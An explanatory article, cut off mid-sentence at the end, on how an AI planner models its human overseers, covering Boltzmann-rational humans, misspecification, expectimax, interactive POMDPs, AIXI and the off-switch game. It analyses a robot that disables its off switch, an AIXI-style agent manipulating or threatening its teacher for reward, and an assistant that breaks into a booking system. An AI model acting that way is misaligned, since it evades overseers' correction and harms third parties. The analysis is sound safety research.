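# Planning under a misspecified model of human overseers

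## What does it mean to plan with a model of the people who oversee you?

An agent that plans compares its possible actions by predicting where each would lead. When people supervise the agent, it also has to predict their reactions. They may approve what it proposes, refuse it, correct it or switch the agent off. Researchers who study planning with a model of human overseers examine how these predictions shape the agent's choices and what goes wrong when they are bad. Their work draws on decision theory, game theory and AI safety, where the agent is usually a robot or a software assistant.

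The *planner* is the agent whose choices are under study. An *overseer* is any person who can approve, refuse, correct or stop what the planner does. The planner picks the action with the highest value according to its model, so an error in the model can lead it to choose the wrong action.

### Choosing by expected value

The basic vocabulary comes from decision theory. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, builds the standard problem from a state of the world that the agent cannot see, an observation that carries some information about that state, an action, and a *utility*, which is a number for how good the action turns out to be in that state. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each observation. The *expected value* of an action is its average utility over the possible states, with each state weighted by its probability given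 the observation:

$$U(a \mid o) = \sum_s p(s \mid o)\, u(s, a)$$

An agent that cares only about the average does best by taking, after each observation, the action for which this sum is highest.

Here is an example with fictitious numbers, which later sections use again. A planner handles a company's payments and has prepared a batch. With probability 0.8 the batch is sound, and sending it is worth +10. With probability 0.2 it is faulty, and sending it is worth −30. The planner can send the batch now (act), submit it to a reviewer (ask), or drop it (stop). Stopping is worth 0. Acting is worth

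0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 8 − 6 = 2.

If those were the only two options the planner would send the batch, although one batch in five does serious damage.

Asking is harder to value because the payoff depends on a person's verdict. Simeone treats handing the decision to a human as another possible action and mentions that it can be scored either by a fixed penalty for abstaining or by the utility of whatever the human decides. The second score requires predicting the human's decision, so predicting the overseer becomes part of predicting the action's consequences.

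Let *r* be the reviewer's accuracy, the probability of a correct verdict. A correct verdict approves a sound batch or refuses a faulty one. The planner sends an approved batch and drops a refused one, which leaves four cases:

| Batch | Verdict | Probability | Payoff | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | approve (correct) | 0.8*r* | +10 | 8*r* |
| sound | refuse (wrong) | 0.8(1 − *r*) | 0 | 0 |
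| faulty | refuse (correct) | 0.2*r* | 0 | 0 |
| faulty | approve (wrong) | 0.2(1 − *r*) | −30 | −6(1 − *r*) |

The last column adds up to 8*r* − 6(1 − *r*), which is 8*r* − 6 + 6*r*, or **14*r* − 6**.

Asking a perfect reviewer (*r* = 1) is worth 8, the value of sending every sound batch and no faulty one. At *r* = 0.9, asking is worth 6.6. If the reviewer flips a coin (*r* = 0.5), the verdict is unrelated to the state of the batch, so asking is worth 1, halfway between the value of sending the batch and the value of dropping it.

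For simplicity, the formula assumes that review takes no time or resources, the reviewer is equally reliable on sound and faulty batches, the planner always abides by the verdict, and no one can recall a batch once the planner has sent it. *The Oversight Game* (2025) has a similar structure, except that both sides move at the same time: the agent chooses whether to play or ask while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human also cannot override an agent that plays, so safety depends on the agent choosing to ask.

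### Beliefs about the reviewer

The planner will rarely know *r*. It has a belief about *r*, in the form of probabilities over the possible values. The *prior* is that belief before some piece of evidence arrives and the *posterior* is the belief afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them. In the notation of Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*,

$$\pi(\theta \mid y) \propto \pi(\theta)\, p(y; \theta)$$

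where θ is the unknown quantity, *y* is the data, and *p*(*y*; θ), the *likelihood*, is the probability of seeing those data if θ were the true value.

Suppose the planner considers two kinds of reviewer equally likely, a careful one with *r* = 0.9 and a careless one with *r* = 0.6. The average accuracy is 0.75, so asking is worth 4.5. If the planner then learns that this reviewer judged an earlier batch correctly, the probability that the reviewer is careful rises to (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6. Average accuracy rises to 0.78 and the value of asking to 4.92. If the earlier verdict was wrong instead, the probability falls to 0.2 and the value of asking to 3.24. Because the value of asking, 14*r* − 6, is linear in *r*, the planner needs only the average accuracy for a single decision like this one and can ignore the spread around it.

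The planner calculates the likelihood using a *human model*, which is its assumption about how an overseer's behaviour depends on the situation and on what the overseer wants. In the payment example, the human model is about as simple as it can be, a single number that is the same for every batch.

### The noisily rational human

Most of the literature uses something richer. A perfectly rational person would always pick the option with the highest utility. Real people slip, and it is plausible that they slip more often when little hangs on the choice. The *noisily rational* model turns this into a formula. The probability that a person picks option *c* is proportional to exp(utility/β):

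$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(U(c)/\beta)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(U(c')/\beta)}$$

The other common name is Boltzmann-rational, after a distribution in statistical mechanics. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses this form for a human who gives orders to a robot. When β is near zero, the person almost always picks the best option. As β grows, differences in utility affect the choice less, until every option is about equally likely.

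The meaning of β varies between papers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) multiply utility by β instead of dividing by it, so in their notation a large β means a rational person.

Consider a noisily rational payment reviewer who can see whether the batch is sound. Refusing is worth 0 and approving is worth *U*, which is +10 or −30. With two options the formula reduces to

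$$P(\text{approve}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\beta)}$$

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same rule for the human in its one-round model of a robot that can act, ask or switch itself off. At β = 5 the reviewer approves 88% of sound batches and about 0.25% of faulty ones. At β = 20 the reviewer approves 62% and 18%. Wrongly refusing a sound batch forgoes 10 and wrongly approving a faulty one loses 30, so the less harmful mistake is more common. Except at the extremes of β, then, this reviewer has no single accuracy *r*. A planner that mistook a noisily rational reviewer for one equally accurate on both kinds of batch, or the reverse, would misjudge the value of asking.

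Tan and colleagues list reasons for the formula's popularity. A single parameter covers the range from random to optimal choice. The formula satisfies Luce's choice axiom, under which the relative odds of two options do not depend on the other options available. It can also be justified as the maximum-entropy distribution, roughly the one that assumes least beyond certain constraints taken from observed behaviour. But they argue that much human error is not random noise. People respond to how a question is framed, weigh losses more heavily than gains, anchor on irrelevant figures and misjudge very small and very large probabilities. These errors are biased in particular directions, so averaging over many choices does not remove them.

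The objection has force because, for any finite β above zero, the formula makes the better of two options the more likely choice. No such β can account for someone who reliably picks the worse option, unless the planner revises its view of what that person wants.

### Uncertainty, miscalibration and misspecification

A planner can be uncertain about what its overseer will do even when its model of the overseer is correct. Suppose the reviewer is right nine times in ten and the planner's belief is *r* = 0.9. The planner cannot know today's verdict in advance, but its estimate of 6.6 for asking is correct on average. More information might reduce this uncertainty.

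The usual test of whether stated probabilities deserve trust is *calibration*. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) explains it with weather forecasts. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time. The paper also shows why this matters for decisions. If carrying an umbrella on a dry day has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught without one has a loss of 0.9, the best rule is to carry it whenever the chance of rain is at least 10%. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can apply that rule to it directly, even if a better forecast exists. But a forecaster who quotes the long-run average every day is also perfectly calibrated, and those forecasts don't help anyone tell a wet day from a dry one.

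A *miscalibrated belief* is a probability that differs from the true frequency, within a model whose form is correct. Suppose the planner still believes *r* = 0.9, but the reviewer is right only 60% of the time, on every kind of batch and at every hour. A single probability is enough to describe this reviewer, but the planner has the wrong value for it. It expects 6.6 from asking and gets 2.4 on average.

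In Jewson's definition, a model is *misspecified* if no value of its parameters generates the data. For example, a reviewer might be right 90% of the time in the morning and 50% of the time in the afternoon, while the planner's model assumes a single accuracy, *r*, for the whole day. No value of *r* describes that reviewer. If equal numbers of batches arrive in each half of the day, *r* = 0.7 matches how often the reviewer is right overall, and the planner values asking at 3.8 all day. The true value of asking is 6.6 in the morning but only 1 in the afternoon, when sending the batch outright would be worth 2.

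The planner in that case is calibrated over the whole day, so a good overall record doesn't prove that its model is good. Gopalan and Hu give the same warning about a predictor of disease risk that is calibrated for the population but badly miscalibrated for patients with a particular medical history.

The distinction also affects how much more data can help. Jewson notes that the prior's influence shrinks as data accumulate, but that more data generally does not fix misspecification. A longer record of verdicts would bring the planner's estimate closer to 0.7, but the planner would still learn nothing about afternoons because its model has no variable for the time of day. Milli and colleagues similarly distinguish between a robot that has the wrong β for its human, which is a wrong number, and one that lacks some of the features the human cares about, which is a fault in the form of the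 model.

Two examples from the literature show how ordinary such faults are. In their work on inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what people want from what they do), Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A model that assumes people always know the full situation will infer that this person wanted something other than a drink, perhaps the walk. *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a user who asks an assistant for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces somebody else's reservation. The user sees a confirmed table and gives a thumbs up. In both examples the person lacks a fact, and a model that doesn't allow for ignorance takes their behaviour to show what they want. Dragan recommends that AI models stay uncertain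 about what people want, but adds that this does not handle systematically biased feedback.

Economists use slightly different categories. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, distinguish *risk*, where the decision maker knows the probabilities; *ambiguity*, where it is unclear which of several models or parameter values is correct; and *misspecification*, where every model on the list may be wrong. Risk and ambiguity both fall under honest uncertainty as described here. The economists point out that formal decision theory has often assumed that the correct model is on the decision maker's list, an assumption they call questionable.

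### Assistance games

Much of the work on these questions uses a framework called the *assistance game*. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who act in the same world and receive the same payoff, which depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human observes θ, but the robot starts with only a prior over it. The robot watches what the human does, updates its belief about θ, and chooses actions to maximise the expected discounted sum of shared payoffs. Because they share a payoff, the human has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither is a separate goal. The paper also proves that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state of the world and the robot's belief about θ, so the robot can forget the rest of the history.

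The payment example is similar. The planner and reviewer also want the same outcome, but here the planner lacks a fact about the batch, and the reviewer knows that fact imperfectly.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, scaled assistance games up to a house-building task in the video game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) extends the framework to repeated interactions in which human and robot both learn their policies. The robot still needs a model of the human, because it can learn about θ from an action only if it assumes something about how people with different wishes would act. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, for example, still begin from a noisily rational human. Laidlaw and colleagues list accurate modelling of human behaviour as one of the two main obstacles to using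 assistance games in complex settings, along with the amount of computation required. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also cautioned in 2016 that the optimal pair of policies is the best that human and robot could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, and a real robot has no such agreement with the person it assists.

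## How does an expectimax planner turn a belief about an overseer into an action?

The payment calculations so far looked one decision ahead. Most plans run longer: the planner acts, someone responds, and the planner acts again. *Expectimax* extends expected-value reasoning to such sequences. It lays out the possible futures as a tree and gives every point in the tree a value, starting from the ends and working back. Where the planner moves, the value is the maximum over the branches. Where something outside the planner's control decides what comes next, the point is a *chance node* and its value is the probability-weighted average. In symbols, for a node *n*:

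$$V(n) = \begin{cases} u(n) & \text{if the plan ends at } n \\ \max_a V(n_a) & \text{if the planner moves at } n \\ \sum_c P(c \mid n)\, V(n_c) & \text{if } n \text{ is a chance node} \end{cases}$$

Here *n<sub>a</sub>* is the node that action *a* leads to, and *n<sub>c</sub>* is the node that outcome *c* leads to. In an example from the University of Washington's *ExpectiMax* lecture slides (2024), a chance node leads to outcomes worth 8, 24 and −12 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, so its value is 4 + 8 − 2 = 10.

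### The payment example as a tree

At the root the planner chooses between stopping, acting and asking. Stopping ends the plan at 0. Acting leads to a chance node (sound or faulty) worth 2. Asking leads to a chance node for the verdict, and a reviewer with accuracy *r* = 0.9 approves with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. After the verdict the planner moves again, with a new belief about the batch:

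| Verdict | Probability | Batch is sound with probability | Sending is worth | Dropping is worth | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | 0.74 | 0.72 / 0.74 ≈ 0.97 | 8.92 | 0 | 8.92 |
| refuse | 0.26 | 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31 | −17.69 | 0 | 0 |

The verdict node is therefore worth 0.74 × 8.92 + 0.26 × 0 = 6.6. The root takes the largest of 0, 2 and 6.6, so the planner asks.

The earlier formula for asking assumed that the planner always follows the verdict. In this tree, the planner can choose whether to follow it, and at *r* = 0.9 it still does, because sending a refused batch would lose almost 18 on average. If the planner had to commit in advance, it could ask and then send regardless, which is worth 2, or ask and then drop the batch regardless, which is worth 0. The planner in this tree gets 4.6 more than the better of these, entirely because it can choose after hearing the verdict.

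### The cost of looking further ahead

If the planner has *b* actions at each turn and each can lead to *n* outcomes, every round multiplies the number of end points in the tree by *bn*, so *m* rounds give about (*bn*)<sup>*m*</sup>. Three actions with two outcomes each give about 60 million end points over ten batches. In backgammon, two dice have 21 distinct rolls and a player has around 20 legal moves. According to the University of Washington slides, a search of depth two then covers more than a billion positions.

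An expectimax planner usually stops at a fixed depth and uses an estimate in place of the true value. Chance nodes limit the harm this does, because the probability of reaching any particular node shrinks with depth. Skipping branches is harder than in games like chess, where a program can abandon a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. An average depends on every outcome, so the planner can skip a branch only if it knows how good or bad the unexamined outcomes could be.

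*Monte Carlo tree search* avoids the full tree by sampling. It repeatedly walks down from the root, adds a node, plays out the rest of the episode with randomly drawn moves, and uses the result to update the averages of the nodes it passed. A common rule for choosing a branch on the way down scores it by

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

where *w*/*n* is the average result of the *n* visits to that branch so far, *N* is the number of visits to its parent and *c* sets how much to favour neglected branches. The search spends most of its effort on lines that look promising.

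Sampling can miss rare reactions. If an overseer responds to some action by shutting everything down one time in a thousand, 500 playouts of that action have about a 61% chance of including no shutdown. Sampling also doesn't correct the probabilities themselves. If playouts draw verdicts at *r* = 0.9, extra computing time only brings the planner's estimate closer to 6.6, however often the actual reviewer errs.

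### What each type of node assumes

A designer who puts another agent into the tree must choose its node type. A chance node represents an agent that follows a known distribution. A *min node*, whose value is the lowest among its branches, represents an agent that does whatever is worst for the planner, and a max node represents one that does whatever is best for the planner. A search that mixes chance nodes with max and min nodes is called *expectiminimax*. Backgammon programs use it to handle dice and an opponent in one tree.

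The planner's best action can depend on whether it expects a hostile agent or chance to determine the outcome. Suppose one action leads to outcomes worth 10 and 10, and another to outcomes worth 9 and 100. Against a hostile agent, the planner should take the first action, because the agent would hold the second to 9. If a fair coin toss determines the outcome, the second action is better because its expected value is 54.5.

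The University of Washington slides show what happens when the assumption is wrong, using Pac-Man with five games per condition. Against a ghost that hunted Pac-Man, a planner that modelled the ghost with min nodes won all five games and averaged 483 points. A planner that optimistically modelled the same ghost as random won one game and averaged −303, almost 800 points lower. Against a ghost that moved at random, both planners won every game, and the min-node planner, now too pessimistic, scored 493, 10 points below the other planner's 503.

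That lopsided result doesn't carry over to overseers in general. The payment example comes out the other way, if the reviewer can see the state of the batch and the planner has to abide by the verdict:

| Node for the reviewer | Assumed behaviour | Value of asking | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| chance, *r* = 0.9 | right nine times in ten | 6.6 | ask |
| max | always gives the verdict that pays best | 8 | ask |
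| min | approves faulty batches, refuses sound ones | −6 | act, worth 2 |

If the reviewer's actual accuracy is 0.9, the optimistic planner gets less than it predicted on average but still makes the right choice. The pessimistic planner loses 4.6 per batch by avoiding a competent reviewer. The max node does no harm here because the planner and reviewer have the same goal. If the planner gained from every batch it sent, sound or not, a max node would represent a reviewer who approves every batch.

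The slides stress that the probabilities at a chance node can describe the planner's ignorance of a choice that the other agent makes deliberately. In their example, an opponent searches two moves deep and follows the result 80% of the time, moving at random otherwise. With two moves available, the opponent's preferred one gets probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. To find out which move that is, the planner has to simulate the opponent's search at every chance node.

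### A left turn in traffic

*Contingencies from Observations* (Rhinehart, He and colleagues, 2021) tested several of these assumptions in a driving simulator. In one scenario, a robot car has to turn left across the path of an oncoming car whose driver may or may not yield. The robot can find out by edging into the intersection, which signals that it is trying to turn, and watching how the other driver responds.

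One planner chose paths for both cars together. It searched for the pair that would bring the robot to its goal, satisfy any constraints on the two cars and be likely under a learned model of how cars behave around each other. Human drivers are fairly likely to yield, and yielding helps the robot reach its goal, so the best pair always had the human yielding. The robot then drove as if the human were certain to yield. This is close to giving the other driver a max node, with a penalty for improbable behaviour.

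Another planner averaged over what the human might do but committed to a single path in advance. No fixed path through the intersection is both quick and safe, so it waited outside until the other car had gone. The planner that Rhinehart and colleagues propose instead chooses a policy of entering, watching the other driver, and then turning or waiting depending on what that driver does. Asking the reviewer and choosing after the verdict is the same kind of policy.

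Each planner made 30 left turns. A run counted as near-expert if the robot arrived as quickly as an expert driver would and had no near-collisions.

| Planner | Reached the goal | Near-expert runs |
|---|---|---|
| chooses both cars' paths | 30 | 9 |
| one fixed path for the robot | 30 | 0 |
| path depends on the other driver | 29 | 28 |

The joint planner had a near-collision every time the other car failed to yield. It performed near expert level 12 times out of 30 when overtaking on a highway and 9 times out of 30 on right turns. The planner that adapted to the other driver did so 27 times out of 30 in both cases.

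These two planners used the same learned model, so the comparison isolates the effect of how they planned. Rhinehart and colleagues trained the model on hand-written driving policies that covered every outcome, including drivers who refuse to yield. The joint planner therefore had information that the human might keep going. It failed because its search treated the human's decision as one it could choose. A payment planner could make the same mistake by promising a supplier money today because its best plan includes a prompt approval. The experiment is weaker evidence about real traffic, since the other drivers were simulated and behaved in ways the training data had covered.

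### When the overseer's type is unknown

A planner that doesn't know how its overseer behaves can plan with a belief about that too. The standard framework is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a sequential decision problem in which the agent cannot see the state of the world and keeps a probability distribution *b* over the possible states. If the state includes the type of overseer, the planner is uncertain about the overseer in the same way as about everything else. The value of a belief, in a slightly simplified version of the notation in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, is

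$$U(b) = \max_a \left\{ \sum_s b(s)\, R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_o \Pr(o \mid a, b)\; U(b_{a,o}) \right\}$$

*R* is the immediate reward, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and *o* is what the planner observes after action *a*. Bayes' rule gives the updated belief *b<sub>a,o</sub>* after that action and observation. The planner therefore applies Bayes' rule inside the tree, working out what it would believe in each imagined future and what it would do given that belief.

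Suppose the planner handles two batches in a row, without discounting, and must follow any verdict it asks for. The company audits every batch afterwards, so the planner learns whether a verdict was right. With the earlier pair of equally likely reviewers, careful (*r* = 0.9) and careless (*r* = 0.6), the audit does not change the plan, because asking about the second batch is better than acting even after a wrong verdict.

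If the alternative to a careful reviewer is a confused one who is right only 30% of the time, rather than a careless one, average accuracy is 0.6 and asking about the first batch is worth 2.4. If the verdict proves correct, which has probability 0.6, the reviewer is careful with probability 0.75 and asking about the second batch is worth 4.5. If it proves wrong, the probability of a careful reviewer falls to 0.125 and asking is worth −0.75, so the planner would send the second batch without asking, which is worth 2. Before the first verdict, the expected value of the second batch is therefore 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.5, and that of the whole plan is 5.9. A planner that sends the first batch without asking gets 2, learns nothing about the reviewer, and can expect 2.4 from asking about the second, for a total of 4.4. Of the 1.5 difference, 0.4 comes from the first batch and 1.1 from learning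 about the reviewer before deciding what to do with the second.

Information about the reviewer has value only if it could change a later action, and the planner can assign probability only to the reviewer types on its list.

### Overseers who model the planner

The reviewers above have fixed habits, but a human reviewer also has beliefs, including some about the planner. An ordinary POMDP cannot represent those beliefs, because it can model other agents only as noise in how the world changes.

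Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi use a standard puzzle to show the drawback of modeling another player as fixed noise. A tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The agent's reward is 10 for opening the prize door, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. An agent that is alone and hears two growls from the left can be 97% sure of the tiger's position. If another player opens a door in a fifth of all turns, after which the tiger is placed at random, the same two growls justify only 95% confidence, and the expected reward for opening the other door falls from about 6.7 to 4.8. Because the noise level is a fixed part of the model, the agent never gets better at predicting the other player.

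The *interactive POMDP*, which dates from 2005, expands the state to include a model of the other agent as well as the physical situation. Some of these models are simple, such as one in which every action is equally likely, or one in which the other agent draws its actions from a fixed but unknown distribution. Others, called intentional models, give the other agent its own beliefs and preferences and assume that it acts rationally on them. After each step, the planner updates its belief about both the world and the other agent. To do so, it predicts what the other agent did, what that agent observed, and how the observation changed that agent's beliefs. In this framework, no agent can read or directly alter another's model, so the planner can influence what a reviewer believes only by changing something the reviewer can see.

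An intentional model of the reviewer can contain the reviewer's model of the planner, which can contain a model of the reviewer, and so on without end. This nesting makes exact solutions impossible, so Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop it at a finite level. A level-0 agent treats all other agents as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about level-0 agents, a level-2 agent has beliefs about agents up to level 1, and the planner solves the levels from the bottom up. With at most *M* models at each level, a planner at level *l* has to solve on the order of *M<sup>l</sup>* POMDPs, so ten models and three levels mean about a thousand. With an infinite horizon the problem is undecidable, as it already is for ordinary POMDPs. In *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014) reduce the computation by sampling beliefs at each level, but this doesn't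 reduce the number of possible policies.

The cut-off assumes a limit on how deeply the overseer reasons. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi note that an agent at any finite level may fail to predict one that reasons more deeply. For example, a level-1 payment planner might submit only the batches it has doubts about. The reviewer could notice this pattern, start to treat submission as a warning sign and refuse more often. The planner has no model in which the reviewer draws conclusions from the planner's habits, so it can explain the refusals only by deciding that the reviewer is strict or that the batches are worse than it thought.

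### AIXI: an expectimax over all computable environments

How far would it help to put more models on the list? Marcus Hutter's AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent, takes that idea to its limit. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the action in cycle *k*, in slightly condensed notation, as

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q \in Q} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

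In each cycle the agent performs an action *a* and receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which in this formula is a number and no longer the reviewer's accuracy. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- *q* is a computer program that could be the environment. A universal computer runs *q* on the agent's actions and outputs observations and rewards. The set *Q* contains only the programs whose output matches everything the agent has seen so far, followed by the particular future under consideration.
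- 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> is the program's weight, where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A program that is ten bits shorter counts 1,024 times as much, which builds in a preference for simple explanations.
- The bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final cycle *m*.
- The alternating maxima and sums are expectimax. The maxima are the agent's own moves, and the sums average over what it might perceive in return.

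The planner needs no separate learning step, because a program drops out of the last sum as soon as it contradicts the history. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that AIXI starts out uncertain about the reward function as well as about how the world works. If a person gives rewards by a private standard, AIXI therefore has to infer that standard too.

The environment program *q* includes the human overseer. Hutter imagines a humanoid robot run by AIXI, whose reward combines the state of its battery and body with rewards and punishments from teachers. The teachers' verdicts reach the robot as part of its observations *o* and rewards *r*, so the formula sums over them as chance nodes in the tree. It does not distinguish the part of a program that computes a teacher's judgement from the part that computes the weather. Both are regularities to predict and, where possible, to influence. Hutter lists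 manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward among the social questions his theory raises.

No computer can run AIXI exactly. A program can at best approach AIXI's choices in the limit, with no way to determine how close it is. A scaled-down version called MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the set of all programs with a method from data compression, and the full search tree with Monte Carlo tree search. Hutter reports that it learned to play tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man without being given the rules.

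### The grain of truth problem

A planner that considers every computable environment can still have a misspecified model, because AIXI itself is not computable. As Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, AIXI's hypotheses are the environments that a program can approximate from below. The AIXI agent is harder to compute than that, so a world with a second AIXI in it is not among them. The theorem that the agent's predictions converge to the truth does not apply in such a world, because it assumes that the truth has a positive prior probability.

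A prior has a *grain of truth* if it gives positive probability to the way the other agents actually behave. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that agents who repeatedly play a known game, each choosing optimally given its own beliefs, end up close to a Nash equilibrium if all their priors have a grain of truth. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs over that class.

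*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small class with this property for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Every policy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. The best response to any belief over these policies is another policy of the same kind. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, since a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment.

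Adding the missing policy by hand doesn't help. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, once the first agent allows for the second agent's policy, its beliefs and its best policy both change. The second agent must then allow for that new policy, so its own policy changes too. The solution requires a class that already contains the agents who reason about it.

Leike and colleagues construct such a class with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above some threshold, even when the program consults the same oracle. A program could ask which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. The oracle avoids this contradiction by giving each answer at random half the time, which makes both outputs equally likely. Programs with access to the oracle include every computable policy and the Bayes-optimal policies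 over the whole class. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, point out that the 2016 paper had not fully stated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Like AIXI, these agents can be approximated ever more closely but not computed exactly. A grain of truth also does not guarantee good behaviour in an unknown environment, since an agent whose prior makes experiments look disastrous may never try them.

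If a human overseer's behaviour is computable, AIXI's list of possible environments includes one containing that overseer, so AIXI has its grain of truth. A planner that someone can build has a far shorter list, and a reviewer who thinks about the planner may well be too complex to appear on it. The problem is worst when overseers check the planner's work with a second system of equal power or a copy of the planner, because the planner would have to simulate a process at least as complex as its own reasoning to predict their verdicts exactly.

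## When does an expected-value planner let the overseer decide?

A planner can have correct beliefs about its overseer and still choose to take an action without consulting the overseer. Its choice depends on how unsure it is that the action is good and on how closely the overseer's verdict follows the action's real value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out how these two factors trade off in the off-switch game, a one-round model of when a robot would let a person switch it off.

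### The off-switch game

The robot, which is the planner here, has one action in mind. The action is worth *U* to the human, who knows *U* but can't write her preferences down for the robot. The robot has only a probability distribution over *U*. It moves first and has three options. It can act, which bypasses the human, for instance by disabling the off switch. It can ask, which means announcing the action and waiting while the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Or it can stop, by switching itself off. Robot and human receive the same payoff:

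| Robot's move | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| ask | 0 | *U* |
| act | *U* | *U* |
| stop | 0 | 0 |

The robot would disable the switch only to make sure that a worthwhile action goes ahead, because it places no value on staying on for its own sake.

Let π(*U*) be the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. Asking is then worth the average of π(*U*)*U*, and the robot's incentive to defer is the difference between that and its best alternative:

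$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\, 0\}$$

If Δ is positive, the robot asks. If Δ is negative, it acts when *E*[*U*] is positive and stops when *E*[*U*] is negative.

The main theorem concerns a rational human, who allows the action exactly when *U* is at least 0. In that case

$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\Pr(U>0),\;\; E[-U \mid U<0]\Pr(U<0)\,\}$$

The left-hand term is the gain the robot would forgo by stopping when the action is good, and the right-hand term is the harm it would cause by acting when the action is bad. Neither can be negative, so asking is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, both terms are positive and asking is strictly best. In the payment example with a perfect reviewer, the forgone gain is 0.8 × 10 = 8 and the avoided harm is 0.2 × 30 = 6, so Δ is 6, the difference between asking (worth 8) and sending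 the batch (worth 2).

The proof is a version of the standard result in decision theory that free information can't lower the expected value of a decision, because the decision maker can always ignore it. The robot learns from the human's answer whether *U* is positive or negative, and the human then does what the robot would have done if it had known this.

This reasoning holds even for a robot very confident in its action, but the incentive shrinks as confidence grows. Suppose the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean 1. With a standard deviation of 2, the robot assigns a 31% chance to the action being harmful, and Δ is about 0.40. With a standard deviation of 1, that chance falls to 16% and Δ to about 0.08. Δ approaches zero as the standard deviation does.

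A planner that is unsure what something is worth can usually replace the uncertain value with its average without changing its behavior. This works only if the planner will learn nothing more about the value before it has to choose, and an off switch held by someone who knows *U* breaks this condition. The same algebra applies to the payment planner, which is uncertain about the batch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise note that a robot with perfect knowledge of a person's wishes may still lack a crucial fact that the person has.

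### A random reviewer and an informative one

The result depends on the human's answer being linked to *U*. To show this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace the human with a chance node that allows the action with a fixed probability *p*, whatever the action is worth. Asking is then worth *pE*[*U*], which can't exceed the larger of the value of acting and the value of stopping. They compare this kind of shutdown to a lightning strike, which a robot has no reason to risk.

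If the reviewer in the payment example approves at random with probability *p*, asking is worth 2*p*. Even at *p* = 0.99 that is 1.98, slightly less than the 2 from sending the batch without asking. Asking is worth less because random refusals block sound and faulty batches at the same rate, and the average batch is worth sending.

Asking a reviewer with accuracy *r* is worth 14*r* − 6. This exceeds 2, the value of sending the batch without asking, when *r* is above 4/7 (about 57%). Between 3/7 and 4/7, asking is better than dropping the batch but worse than sending it.

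How often a reviewer says yes does not reveal which kind of reviewer it is. At *r* = 0.9 the reviewer approves 74% of batches, and asking is worth 6.6. If the reviewer approved 74% of batches at random, asking would be worth 1.48. The gap of 5.12 is the *covariance* between verdict and value, a measure of how far the two move together. In general,

$$E[\pi(U)\,U] = E[\pi(U)]\,E[U] + \mathrm{Cov}(\pi(U),\,U)$$

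A planner that logged only the overall approval rate would have a perfectly calibrated figure of 74%, but it would never ask the overseer, because it would use the same approval probability for sound and faulty batches. The expectimax tree for the payment example also represented the verdict with a chance node, but it avoided this mistake by using an approval probability of 90% for a sound batch and 10% for a faulty one.

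### When the overseer makes mistakes

Most overseers are neither rational nor random. For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², a second theorem by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gives

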